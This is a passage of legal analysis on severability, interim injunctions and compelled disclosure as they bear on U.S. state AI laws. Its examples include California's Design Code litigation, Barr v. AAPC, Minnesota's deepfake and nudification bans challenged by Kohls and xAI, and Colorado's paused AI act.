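A general severability clause is enough in an easy case. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit held California's rule on like counts invalid and severed it from the rest of SB 976 in only a few paragraphs. The rule was separate from the other provisions, the remaining default settings and feed restrictions worked without it, and the act had a severability clause.

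### The federal test and other states' rules

The test for federal statutes comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Alaska Airlines, Inc. v. Brock* (1987). When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it required them to give hiring preference to workers who lost their jobs as a result. It also gave each house of Congress a "legislative veto" over the Labor Department's regulations for the programme. The Court later held such vetoes unconstitutional, and the airlines argued that the hiring duty was therefore invalid too.

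The justices kept the hiring duty. Under their test, a court drops only the invalid part if what remains is "fully operative as a law", unless it is evident that Congress would not have enacted the remainder alone. They also asked whether the statute would still work as Congress intended, and how important the veto had been in the "original legislative bargain". A severability clause helps in federal cases as well. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), which ended legislative vetoes, the U.S. Supreme Court relied on one to presume that Congress would have wanted the rest of the immigration statute to survive.

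The federal test is similar to California's functional and volitional requirements, but it more strongly favors keeping the rest of a statute. The remainder of a federal statute survives unless there is clear evidence that Congress would have rejected it. Some California decisions instead require a judge to "say with confidence" that the legislature would have adopted the remainder. Often nobody knows what legislators would have done, and in those cases the remaining provisions survive under the federal wording but may not under California's.

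New York's rule resembles California's volitional requirement. In *People ex rel. Alpha Portland Cement Co. v. Knapp* (1920), Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a court must ask whether the legislature "would have wished the statute to be enforced with the invalid part exscinded" (cut out) or would have wanted no statute. He thought judges should answer with good sense rather than a formula.

Colorado and Minnesota have general severability statutes that apply even when a law has no severability clause. Under their nearly identical wording, a law's valid provisions survive unless they are so "essentially and inseparably connected" with the void provision that a court can't presume the legislature would have enacted them alone, or are too incomplete to carry out the legislature's intent. Minnesota's legislature can opt out by stating in a law that it is not severable.

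Texas's Code Construction Act is even more favourable to the state. When a law has no clause on severability, an invalid provision or application does not affect any others that can take effect without it. Texas courts have still asked whether the valid and invalid parts depend on each other, so the Act does not save every valid part. But even without a clause, a lawyer defending a Texas AI law can ask a judge to save individual applications as well as whole sections.

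### The Design Code's 90-day clause

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act has no severability clause, and its opponents nearly defeated the whole act because of one provision that was constitutional in itself. Under that provision, a business avoided penalties if it corrected a violation within 90 days of written notice from the attorney general and explained in writing how it would prevent further violations.

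California's Age-Appropriate Design Code gave businesses 90 days to correct violations, but only if they were in substantial compliance with the code's duty to assess risks to children. In August 2024, the Ninth Circuit held that this duty was probably unconstitutional and blocked it. The First Amendment allows a state to give businesses time to correct their mistakes, but the court also blocked the 90-day clause because it no longer made grammatical sense without the assessment duty. For the same reason, the court blocked several other provisions that referred to the assessments.

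The remaining law was harsher because businesses no longer had the right to fix a violation before facing penalties. The attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $7,500 for an intentional one, so one negligent violation affecting 100,000 children could cost a business $250 million. NetChoice argued that the legislature had never agreed to such a law, so the rest of the code could not be enforced either.

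Judge Freeman had accepted a version of this argument in 2023. She thought the attorney general had to give businesses notice and 90 days to correct mistakes before enforcing anything else, which is a point about functional separability. The appeals judges doubted it. For example, the code requires businesses to give children an obvious signal when someone is tracking them, and a business can do that with or without the 90 days. The judges left volitional separability open because NetChoice had not yet argued it.

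NetChoice did argue it when the case returned to Freeman. In the Northern District of California's *NetChoice v. AG California* (2025), she agreed with the state that the rest of the code could function without the clause, but held that the legislature might not have passed it. Her main evidence was the bill's history in 2022:

- The versions of February, April and June had no such clause.
- On August 1 the June version went to the Senate Appropriations Committee's "suspense file", where the committee holds bills while it considers their cost.
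- On August 11 an amended version gave businesses 45 days to correct violations.
- On August 22 the final version extended this to 90 days, and the legislature then passed it.

Freeman inferred that legislators could have passed the bill without the clause but chose not to. Buffy Wicks, the bill's co-author, had also highlighted the clause when presenting the final version for a vote. Freeman gave little weight to what Wicks had said in interviews, since other legislators might never have heard it. Freeman could not say with confidence that the code would have passed without the clause, and this was one of her grounds for blocking the entire code.

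In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected that conclusion. Judge Smith pointed out that the August amendments had also altered the rules on age estimation and dark patterns, and exempted broadband providers, telecommunications services and physical products. Any of these changes might have won votes, and there was no evidence that the 90 days had been decisive.

The history is even weaker evidence than Smith suggested. The Appropriations Committee routinely sends bills to the suspense file if they would cost the state more than a modest sum and later releases many of them, so a bill's arrival there doesn't show that legislators disliked it.

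NetChoice also argued that losing the clause had turned a law about compliance into a "punitive, strict liability regime". Smith was not persuaded, because the attorney general still has to sue and, it seems, prove negligence or intent. That reasoning answers the claim of strict liability better than the claim that the law had become punitive, since a careless business that would have paid nothing if it corrected its mistake in time may now owe millions.

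Smith thought that Freeman might have given the state's evidence too little weight. The legislature had declared in the code's opening findings that companies should put children's privacy and safety first. A committee report had criticized existing laws for letting platforms treat all users as adults unless they actually knew a user was a child. Legislators who wanted to close that gap might well have preferred a code without the 90 days to no code. The code had no severability clause, but California's highest court had repeatedly said that the lack of one does not settle whether the rest of a statute survives.

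The judges held that they couldn't tell on this record whether the 90-day clause is volitionally separable, and that NetChoice had therefore not shown it was likely to win on the point. Freeman has to consider the issue again. NetChoice said after the ruling that it looked forward to "making a full showing" in her court.

It is hard to see what evidence NetChoice could offer, since legislators rarely record which clause changed their minds. The unanimous vote for the code suggests that it had more support than it needed, though the amendments may have made the vote unanimous. With so little evidence, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Freeman required confidence that the legislature would have passed the remainder, while the Ninth Circuit required NetChoice to show that it would not have. The Ninth Circuit's approach brings California's test closer to the federal default,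 at least when a challenger seeks a preliminary injunction.

Meanwhile, businesses have lost the 90 days but are still bound by the rest of the code. AI developers could cause a similar result by accident. If a law shields companies from some penalties when they file safety reports, a developer that gets the reporting duty struck down may also lose that protection for itself and everyone else.

### Striking the exemption or the restriction

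A court faces a different choice when an exemption makes a statute unconstitutional. An otherwise content-neutral rule can become content-based by exempting speech on a favoured subject. The court can cure the unequal treatment by striking down the restriction or by removing only the exemption, which would extend the restriction to everyone.

The leading case is about robocalls. Congress banned most automated calls to phones in 1991, and in 2015 it exempted calls to cell phones to collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the federal government. Middle Tennessee State University's *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* explains that political groups that wanted to make automated calls sued to invalidate the entire ban. According to Gibson Dunn (2020), the Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three that the exemption violated the First Amendment, but voted seven to two to sever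 it and keep the whole 1991 ban, so the political groups still could not make their calls.

Justice Kavanaugh wrote the main opinion on severing the exemption in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants, Inc.* (2020). The communications statute that contains the ban has had a severability clause since 1934. The ban had also operated for more than twenty years before Congress added the exemption, so it could clearly work without it. Three of the seven justices who voted to sever thought the exemption was valid, but agreed that it should be the part severed if the majority disagreed.

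FIRE's *First Amendment News 262* noted the irony that the result widened a restriction on speech in a case that speakers brought under the First Amendment. Justice Gorsuch complained in his separate opinion that "not a single person will be allowed to speak more freely". He would have barred the government from enforcing the ban against the plaintiffs. He also objected that severing the exemption hurt debt collectors who had not taken part in the case. Kavanaugh replied that Gorsuch's remedy would harm a far larger group of non-parties, the people whose phones the ban protects. The Court spared the debt collectors from liability for calls they made while the exemption was in force.

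*Barr* gives companies less reason to challenge an AI law just because it exempts someone else. Suppose a state requires every chatbot to disclose that it is not human, but exempts chatbots that give religious guidance. A company that offers secular counselling sues, and the court finds the exemption content-based. If the court removes only the exemption, the religious chatbots must make the disclosure too, and the company that paid for the lawsuit must still make it.

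The company could argue that the disclosure duty is unconstitutional even without the exemption, so removing the exemption would not fix the law. California's AB 2839 had this problem because it singled out election-related deepfakes regardless of its exceptions. The company could also argue that legislators would never have imposed the duty on religious speakers. That argument was unavailable in *Barr*, where the ban predated the exemption. It is much stronger when a legislature passes the rule and the exemption together, as it usually does in a new AI law. State law then determines which one survives.

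### Severing applications

In the cases above, a court could identify the words to strike. But sometimes the same words are valid for some people and invalid for others, and no deletion would separate the two groups. A court can then leave the text intact and forbid officials to apply it in the unconstitutional cases.

The Supreme Court endorsed this approach in *Ayotte v. Planned Parenthood of Northern New England* (2006). New Hampshire required doctors to notify a parent 48 hours before performing an abortion on a minor. The law made no exception for emergencies that threatened the girl's health, and the lower courts had blocked all of it. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for a unanimous Court that they could have blocked the law in those emergencies alone, provided that New Hampshire's legislators would have preferred this to no law at all. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts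 to decide whether they would have.

O'Connor also cautioned that courts should not rewrite a law to save it, and that they come close to doing so when the line between valid and invalid applications is unclear. She repeated a warning from an 1876 case against letting legislatures cast a net wide enough to catch everyone and leave judges to decide who should be set free.

In the Design Code case, NetChoice asked Freeman to block the limits on data use only where they affected the use of personal information "to publish content". She refused because nobody could tell which businesses and conduct such an order would cover. She did agree to consider another provision, which required businesses to enforce their own policies, only as it applied to content policies and community standards, because that line was clear.

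Legislatures can ask courts to save as many of a statute's applications as possible. Texas did so in a 2013 abortion law, whose severability clause required judges to sever every invalid application, even to individual women. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt* (2016), the Supreme Court struck down two of the law's main requirements anyway. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that the clause did not oblige judges to work through a facially invalid provision one application at a time. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that the ruling blocked harmless rules, such as a requirement that clinics have fire alarms, along with the harmful ones.

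Breyer's view may not last. When the Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the majority said that the Court had flouted ordinary rules, including those on severability, in its abortion cases. Lawyers defending an AI law can now argue that *Hellerstedt* was an exception made for abortion. Their opponents can answer that Breyer's concern was practical and unrelated to abortion, because no court can examine thousands of applications in one case.

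California's courts have been cautious about preserving a law's valid applications when others are unconstitutional. Simas & Associates' *Severability of a Statute in California* discusses the *Metromedia* litigation over San Diego's billboard ban. The US Supreme Court found the ban unconstitutional because of how it treated noncommercial messages, and sent the case back for the state court to decide whether the rest could survive under California law. In 1982 the California Supreme Court declined to limit the ban to commercial signs, because that would have left the city with an ordinance different from, and less effective than, the one it had intended.

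Severing a law's invalid applications can undo much of what a plaintiff gains from a facial challenge. The hypothetical ban on chatbots discussing mood with minors, for example, probably fails on its face because it is invalid for 60 of the 80 companies it covers. If the court may sever applications, the state can ask it to block the ban for those 60 companies and leave it in force for the other 20. The Supreme Court has allowed such partial rulings in speech cases. In *Brockett v. Spokane Arcades* (1985), it held that a lower court should have blocked a Washington obscenity law only to the extent that the word "lust" made it cover protected material.

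If courts always severed a law's unconstitutional applications, no law would ever be overbroad, and speakers would have to wait for a court to tell them whether the law could be applied to them. The case for severing is stronger when the statute itself separates the valid applications from the invalid ones, for example by defining companion chatbots separately from customer-service bots. It is weak when the distinction depends on something an outsider can't see, such as whether an algorithm expresses its designers' views.

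### Do courts guess and rewrite?

Critics of severability doctrine object that judges have to guess how a legislature would have voted on a law without its invalid part. No legislature voted for the Design Code without its 90-day clause, or for California's dissolution bill without the payment option. Severing puts such a law into effect, while refusing to sever blocks constitutional provisions. Either way, the judge's own view of the policy may influence the guess.

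Justice Thomas developed this objection in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). The Supreme Court held that Congress could not forbid states to authorize sports betting. It then struck down the rest of the federal act, including a separate ban on private betting operators, because it thought Congress would not have wanted those provisions alone. Thomas joined the decision because nobody had asked the Court to change its approach, but he doubted its legitimacy. He objected that courts were guessing what Congress would have wanted and ruling on provisions that had not injured anyone in the case.

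Thomas's alternative is the practice he attributes to early American courts, in which a judge declines to apply the unconstitutional provision to the plaintiff and does nothing more. If a later case depends on another provision, a court interprets that provision in the ordinary way, including any clause in which the legislature said what should happen if part of the statute is held invalid. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), a law firm resisted a demand for documents from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose director the president could not freely dismiss. The majority held that this protection from dismissal was invalid and severed it. Thomas would only have refused to enforce the demand. In *Barr*, he joined Gorsuch in rejecting the majority's remedy. The Federalist Society summarizes their objection as a claim that severability amounts to rewriting legislation.

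Thomas's approach fits the view that an injunction leaves a statute's text unchanged, and it could have had the odd effect of preserving the Design Code's 90-day clause. The Ninth Circuit blocked that clause because it made no sense without the assessment duty. But if the duty is still in the statute and officials merely can't enforce it, the clause still makes sense, and a business that chose to carry out the assessments could ask for its 90 days.

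Kavanaugh agreed in *Barr* that judges are badly placed to "imaginatively reconstruct a prior Congress's hypothetical intent". He relied instead on the text of a severability clause where there is one, and otherwise on a strong presumption that the rest of the statute survives. This addresses much of Thomas's concern, because a court applying the presumption seldom has to guess at intent and rarely blocks provisions that nobody has shown to be invalid.

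Another reply is that Thomas's approach only postpones the question. A company that has defeated one duty in court still needs to know whether it must comply with the others, and it may face penalties while it waits for a second case. A court also can't always avoid choosing. In *Barr*, the law was unconstitutional because it treated two groups differently, so the justices had to decide which group's treatment should change, at least for the plaintiffs. For state AI laws, state courts and legislatures have adopted tests based on what legislators would have wanted. Thomas's point about injury could still limit which provisions a federal judge may consider, but it would not entitle the judge to replace a state's test with a better one.

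Kavanaugh's presumption also has a drawback. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Severability, Checks & Balances, and Executive Power* considers the many statutes in which Congress gave the executive broad powers subject to a legislative veto. It is plausible that Congress would have granted the power without the veto in any one case, such as *Alaska Airlines*, but hard to believe that it would have done so in all of them. Courts severed the vetoes one statute at a time and left the executive with powers that Congress had meant to supervise.

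State AI laws contain many similar bargains, in which a duty comes with an exemption for small companies, a period to correct violations or protection from private lawsuits. A presumption in favour of severing tends to preserve the duty and discard the concession that made it acceptable. This outcome is fair to a bill's opponents only if legislators chose it beforehand, as they did in *Matosantos*.

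## Interim relief: delay, harm and pauses before judgment

A court can stop an AI law, or leave it in force for years, without deciding whether any part of it is valid. In February 2026 a federal appeals court let Minnesota keep enforcing an election-deepfake law because a challenger had sued too late. In October the same court used a single sentence to block another Minnesota law, on AI-made nude images. Between those rulings, Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the state's main AI act, although no judge had yet considered its merits.

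### The four factors

The modern test for a preliminary injunction comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which environmental groups tried to limit the US Navy's sonar training off Southern California to protect whales. The Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without an injunction, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour an injunction. The lower courts had required only a possibility of irreparable harm. The justices ruled for the Navy on the last two factors without deciding whether it had broken the law.

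Harm is irreparable if money awarded later could not make up for it. This used to be easy to show in speech cases, because a plurality of the Supreme Court said in *Elrod v. Burns* (1976) that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is irreparable harm. In many courts, a plaintiff who will probably win a speech claim therefore gets an injunction almost automatically.

The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, is stricter. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) cites *Maixner v. Eidsness*, a 2026 decision in which the Eighth Circuit reversed an injunction because the trial judge had presumed irreparable harm from a likely First Amendment violation. The Eighth Circuit also requires anyone seeking to block a statute to show that they will probably win, while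 a "fair chance" can be enough in other cases. The Ninth Circuit will sometimes grant an injunction to a plaintiff who raises only serious questions about a law, if denying the injunction would harm the plaintiff far more than granting it would harm the government. An AI company may therefore win interim relief in California on a showing that would fail in Minnesota.

The interim order often matters more than the final judgment because AI products change quickly. A company that removes a feature to comply with a law may have replaced the whole model by the time of trial. Challenges to election laws are even more urgent, since a candidate can't rerun a campaign after winning a lawsuit. Legislatures also amend laws during litigation, so a court may never rule on the original version.

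### *Kohls v. Ellison*

Minnesota's 2023 deepfake law makes it a crime to share a deepfake in the 90 days before an election without the depicted person's consent, if the sharer intends to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Legislators later extended the ban to periods before party conventions and during absentee voting. The law covers only fakes realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe them. Christopher Kohls, who had challenged California's deepfake laws, sued to challenge Minnesota's with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. The trial judge refused a preliminary injunction in January 2025, and the Eighth Circuit upheld the refusal on February 9, 2026.

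Chief Judge Steven Colloton's opinion, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* quotes, held that Kohls lacked standing. Kohls labels his videos as parody, so a reasonable viewer would not believe them and the law does not cover them. He also argued that the law would deter others from sharing his work, but he had no evidence that it had, and users had reshared his fake Kamala Harris video more than 240,000 times.

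Franson had standing because she had reshared the Harris video without a label, but she lost because she had waited 16 months after the law passed to seek interim relief. She blamed the legislature's 2024 amendments, but those changed only the penalties and the periods covered. She also said there had been no federal elections in 2023, and Colloton pointed out that there had been state and local ones. Her vote for the law also weakened her case. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that her delay undercut the "sense of urgency" that normally accompanies such a request.

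The appeal delayed the plaintiffs' case by another year, because they had agreed to pause it in the trial court during the appeal. Their lawyer said they wanted the appeals court's "guidance" on the Constitution. Colloton replied that the court does not give unnecessary guidance, and that the trial judge could probably have decided the case in the meantime. Franson can still ask for a permanent injunction, since her delay counts only against interim relief.

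Under the ruling, judges can still grant relief to some plaintiffs who wait. The Eighth Circuit asked only whether the trial judge had abused her discretion, so a judge who excused a similar delay might also be upheld. A speaker who took up political satire two years after a law passed would have a better excuse than Franson, who had been sharing this kind of material since 2021.

### Minnesota's nudification ban

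The xAI case involved a much shorter delay and much more money. HF 1606, which Governor Tim Walz signed on May 7, 2026, bars website operators, software developers and others from letting people access, download or use tools that "nudify" pictures of real people. A tool does this if it alters or generates an image or video to show an identifiable person's intimate part that the original did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to the person depicted. The law does not cover work in which a human creator applies substantial technical or artistic skill, such as careful editing in Photoshop.

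*Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota’s AI “nudification” ban* (Carmenaty, 2026) reports that violators face a civil penalty of up to $500,000 and that the people depicted can sue for damages. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) notes that the penalty applies to each access, download or use, so one user's edit could cost a company $500,000.

Legislators had heard from three women whose trusted friend had used AI to make sexual images of them and dozens of others from ordinary photographs. An anti-violence group also cited an estimate that an image tool on a large social network had made about three million realistic sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The attorney general's office identifies the tool as xAI's Grok. Only one of the 198 legislators who voted opposed the ban.

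xAI sued Attorney General Keith Ellison on July 27 and asked for emergency relief two days later. The law was due to take effect on August 1. Judge Donovan Frank first suggested that the two sides agree to keep things as they were while he considered the case, but they couldn't. On July 31 he refused a temporary restraining order, a short emergency injunction, because a company that had waited nearly three months did not seem to face immediate harm. The Justice Department then filed in support of xAI, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports.

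Frank refused a preliminary injunction on September 4. He reasoned that if xAI "genuinely feared irreparable harm", it would have acted sooner (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). He also found that the public interest favoured the law, which passed almost unanimously and targets a harm that xAI did not dispute. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its First Amendment claim, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Within days he refused a third request, for an injunction during the appeal (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, 2026).

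The state had a good example of how xAI could have sued earlier. Minnesota had banned prediction markets that spring, and the ban was also due to take effect on August 1. Challengers filed three suits between May 19 and June 3, which gave a judge time to decide them before that date. Ellison's lawyers said xAI's late filing manufactured an emergency in a complicated case.

This is a strong reason to refuse an order on two days' notice, but a weaker one to refuse it in September, after both sides had filed briefs and argued. xAI sued before HF 1606 could be enforced, whereas Franson had faced possible prosecution for more than a year. If the ban does suppress lawful speech, that speech belongs to users who had no control over when xAI sued.

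Ellison's lawyers also argued that xAI would lose only money, which damages could repay. That is doubtful, because sovereign immunity generally prevents a federal court from making a state pay damages, and the Eighth Circuit held in *Iowa Utilities Board v. FCC* (1996) that unrecoverable economic loss is irreparable. The state had a stronger argument about the evidence, because xAI had submitted one declaration and one company policy, and neither estimated its losses. xAI had told the court that it would suspend features for Minnesotans, according to MPR News (2026), and by the time Frank considered the injunction it had modified Grok's image tools there, according to eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. The changes lowered the risk of a fine, but users lost any lawful edits that the tools now blocked.

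### The arguments about overbreadth

xAI calls HF 1606 an overbroad, content-based ban on speech. Much of its case is about lawful pictures that the law might cover:

- It may cover pictures without nudity, because Minnesota's definition of intimate parts includes areas such as the inner thigh. A realistic AI picture of a clothed politician in swimming trunks could count.
- It has no exception for political, artistic, medical or journalistic work.
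- It applies even if the person depicted agrees, so an adult could not use Grok to edit a photograph of herself in this way.
- It holds companies liable even if they forbid nudification and try to prevent it.

xAI also argues that Minnesota could rely on narrower laws, such as the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act and the state's own ban on sharing sexual deepfakes.

Ellison's lawyers reply that xAI is not speaking when it supplies a tool, and that the ban regulates what the tool does. They compare the tool to the DVD-decryption program in *Corley*. They also say xAI can't speak for its users, because it bans the users who make these images and has sued some of them. In their view, satire is safe because a reasonable person would not believe it. They add that anyone who wants a picture of a politician as a shirtless strongman can make it in Photoshop, and that adults who want nude pictures of themselves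 can take them. They argue that laws against sharing come too late, because the victim's dignity suffers as soon as the tool makes the image, and more than half of victims don't know who did it.

The state has better evidence on the comparison that *Moody* requires. xAI stated in its own complaint that in 2026 it had suspended 50,000 accounts and made 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children, and that 244 arrests had followed. Child sexual abuse images and obscenity have no First Amendment protection, so the ban is plainly valid for them. xAI offered no comparable figures for lawful images that the ban would stop, and some of its examples, such as colouring pages and restored family photographs, are outside the ban.

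The state is less convincing when it denies that the law is content-based. An official can tell whether Grok has violated HF 1606 only by looking at what its picture shows, whereas a decryption program unlocks a disc whatever film is on it. The state's position on satire is also hard to follow, because its lawyers say the law fully exempts satire yet advise the satirist with the strongman picture to avoid AI. *Kohls* gives them some support, since a parody label took Kohls's videos outside a similarly worded law. But a user adds such a label when publishing, while HF 1606 applies to the tool when it makes the picture.

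The claim that xAI can't represent its users is also too broad. The company's interests conflict with those of a user who wants to humiliate a classmate, but not with those of a user whose lawful edit it blocks to avoid a $500,000 penalty. The overbreadth rule exists to protect users in the second group.

Minnesota's highest court had already explained what a narrower law might look like. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), it upheld a ban on sharing private sexual images that applied only when consent was lacking and had several exceptions. The court treated the images as protected speech and applied strict scrutiny, as Techdirt points out, although Ellison's lawyers cite the case to show that such images are unprotected. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an early version of HF 1606 but opposed the final one because it thought the bill no longer struck the right balance.

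### The one-sentence injunction

On October 2 the Eighth Circuit granted the injunction that Frank had refused. The one-sentence order gives no reasons, according to Carmenaty. Ellison's office said it strongly disagreed and would keep defending the law while the appeal continued.

News reports leave the scope of the order unclear. The Reuters story in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) describes the law itself as on hold, which would protect every maker of the tools it covers. But the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) describes xAI's original motion as asking to bar enforcement "against xAI". Both Reuters and Carmenaty report that the Eighth Circuit granted the injunction xAI sought. Since *CASA* generally forbids relief broader than the plaintiff needs, the order most likely protects only xAI.

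The company behind a small nudification app should therefore assume that Ellison can still seek penalties from it. The injunction also doesn't stop people depicted in the images from suing xAI for damages, because Ellison is the only defendant.

### Colorado's agreed pause

The Minnesota parties failed to agree on a pause, but the parties to xAI's Colorado case agreed on one within three weeks. Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, was the broadest state law on how businesses use AI. It required developers and users of AI tools to take steps against discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance and similar matters. The legislature had already moved its start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

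xAI sued Attorney General Phil Weiser on April 9. Its claims, which National Law Review lists, rested on free speech, due process, equal protection and the limits on state regulation of interstate commerce. Its main complaint was that the act would force developers to rework their models' output to fit the state's opinions.

The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24, its first court challenge to a state AI law. It argued that the act violated equal protection by making developers "discriminate based on race, sex, religion" and other characteristics, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026). The act expressly allowed AI tools that promote diversity. The department may have relied on equal protection because a 1964 statute lets the attorney general join a suit about discrimination based on race, religion or sex.

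Weiser did not defend the act in court that spring. On the day the department intervened, all three parties asked the court to pause the case because legislators might soon replace the law. StateScoop's *Colorado attorney general to delay enforcing AI law after xAI lawsuit* (2026) quotes the motion, in which Weiser said he did not intend to write rules until the legislative session ended, or to enforce the act until the rules were complete.

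Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved a revised version of the agreement on April 27. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars Weiser from beginning any enforcement, including an investigation, over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion for a preliminary injunction. xAI had not yet filed that motion, which is due 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. The order also covers any law that replaced or amended SB 24-205 in the same session.

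As worded, Chung's order gives companies outside the lawsuit, such as banks and employers, the same protection from Weiser as xAI, because its prohibition covers "alleged violations" by anyone. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* instead describes the agreement as a promise not to enforce the act against xAI. The parties had filed and then replaced an earlier motion, which might explain the difference.

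The order is unusually broad for one issued after *CASA*, but Weiser consented to it. The Supreme Court held in *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986) that a consent decree may provide broader relief than the court could have ordered after a trial. Companies that aren't parties are still in a weaker position than xAI, because they may be unable to ask the court to enforce the agreement against Weiser.

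Chung also found that the pause "does not negatively impact nonparties". That is true of businesses that would have had to comply, but harder to accept for the job applicants and tenants the act was supposed to protect. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil rights advocacy group, told StateScoop that the delay could harm them.

Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1. The Senate passed it on May 7 and the House on May 9, and Governor Jared Polis was expected to sign it, according to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026). The bill repeals the 2024 scheme, including its risk-management programmes and impact assessments, and regulates automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people. From January 1, 2027, an employer using such a tool would have to:

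- tell applicants and employees that it uses the tool;
- explain the tool's role within 30 days of a decision against someone;
- let that person correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask a human to reconsider; and
- keep records for three years.

xAI thus saw the legislature vote to repeal the law it had attacked before a judge had read a full argument against it. The lawsuit may not have been the main cause. Polis had wanted changes since he signed the original act, and a working group had published its own narrower plan in March, before xAI sued. In Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), one of the act's sponsors, Brianna Titone, predicted a rewrite and called the late timing "par for the course". But the intervention and the pause gave legislators who wanted a stronger law little reason to hold out, since Weiser would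 not have enforced the old one on June 30 anyway.

### Orders without reasons

The Eighth Circuit restricted what Ellison may do without giving its reasons. Courts use much the same four factors for an injunction during an appeal as for a preliminary injunction, so the judges presumably thought that xAI had a good chance of winning and would be harmed in the meantime. They may have been most troubled by the ban's breadth, or by Frank's reliance on delay. The order doesn't overrule *Kohls*, which remains the Eighth Circuit's published explanation of how to weigh delay.

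Even when a judge gives reasons for an interim order, the findings do not bind the court at trial, as the Supreme Court held in *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981). But the reasons help people outside the case. When the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit explained why it had let Texas enforce its app-store law, lawyers elsewhere could adopt or dispute its view of commercial speech. By contrast, a developer challenging a similar ban in Iowa can cite the Minnesota order only as a sign that the Eighth Circuit will sometimes block such a ban.

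That sign may still guide other judges. In *Trump v. Boyle* (2025), the Supreme Court said that its interim orders should guide lower courts when they consider interim relief in similar cases, although the orders don't settle the merits. If another maker of image tools brought the same claim, a trial judge in Minnesota might treat the Eighth Circuit's order the same way. But the judge would have to guess which facts mattered. One might be xAI's safeguards against nude images, which an app built for nudification would lack.

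Chung issued Colorado's order under a test for pausing litigation. He considered the convenience of the parties and the court, the effect on outsiders and the public interest. He did not apply the *Winter* factors, so the order does not predict whether the act is constitutional. Weiser conceded nothing about the act's validity, and he can defend its replacement in full. Another state with a similar law has no reason to treat the pause as a defeat.

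### Penalties for conduct during a pause

If xAI restores Grok's full image tools in Minnesota under the injunction and then loses the appeal, it will face the question the Supreme Court left open in *Edgar v. MITE*, whether a state can penalize conduct that an injunction protected. At the maximum penalty, 200 violations would cost xAI $100 million.

*Oklahoma Operating Co. v. Love* (1920) helps xAI. In that case, a laundry company challenged the prices a state commission had set for it. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that even if the company lost, the court should bar penalties that had built up during the lawsuit, provided the company had reasonable grounds for its challenge. Minnesota could answer that the laundry could test the prices in Oklahoma's courts only by disobeying and risking heavy fines. xAI, by contrast, was able to sue before HF 1606 took effect, and it could obey the law while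 it waited for a final ruling.

xAI is more exposed for the nine weeks between August 1 and October 2, when the law was in force and no order protected it. It can't claim to have relied on an injunction that it didn't yet have. The changes it made to Grok for Minnesota users reduce the danger, but only as far as they worked, because the ban has no exception for companies that tried to comply.

Colorado's order applies according to when a violation occurs, so companies should not face penalties after the pause ends for what they did during it. The protection should also outlast Weiser's time in office, because xAI sued him in his official capacity and the order binds his successor. Chung or another judge could still modify the order, since it is not a final judgment. If that happened, companies outside the case could argue that a state may not punish people for relying on its own officials'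 assurances. The Supreme Court accepted that argument for criminal convictions in *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), but it is less certain to work against civil penalties.

A company that wins a contested injunction can ask the judge for similar wording. The state will probably object, citing Justice Stevens's view in *MITE* that federal judges have no power to grant such immunity.

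## Disclosure and safety-reporting duties for AI developers

Most AI safety statutes in the United States require developers to publish or report information but let them decide what to build. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the main examples. Companies usually object less to these duties than to licences or bans, but requiring a company to speak can raise a First Amendment problem that a licence doesn't. The problem is mild when a company must state facts about its own product but severe when it must give opinions on a disputed subject, and safety reports usually contain both.

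### Facts, opinions and controversy

The lenient test for compelled disclosures comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised in a newspaper that he would represent women injured by a contraceptive device and that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. Ohio's rules required him to add that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld that requirement because an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in withholding accurate facts about the service.

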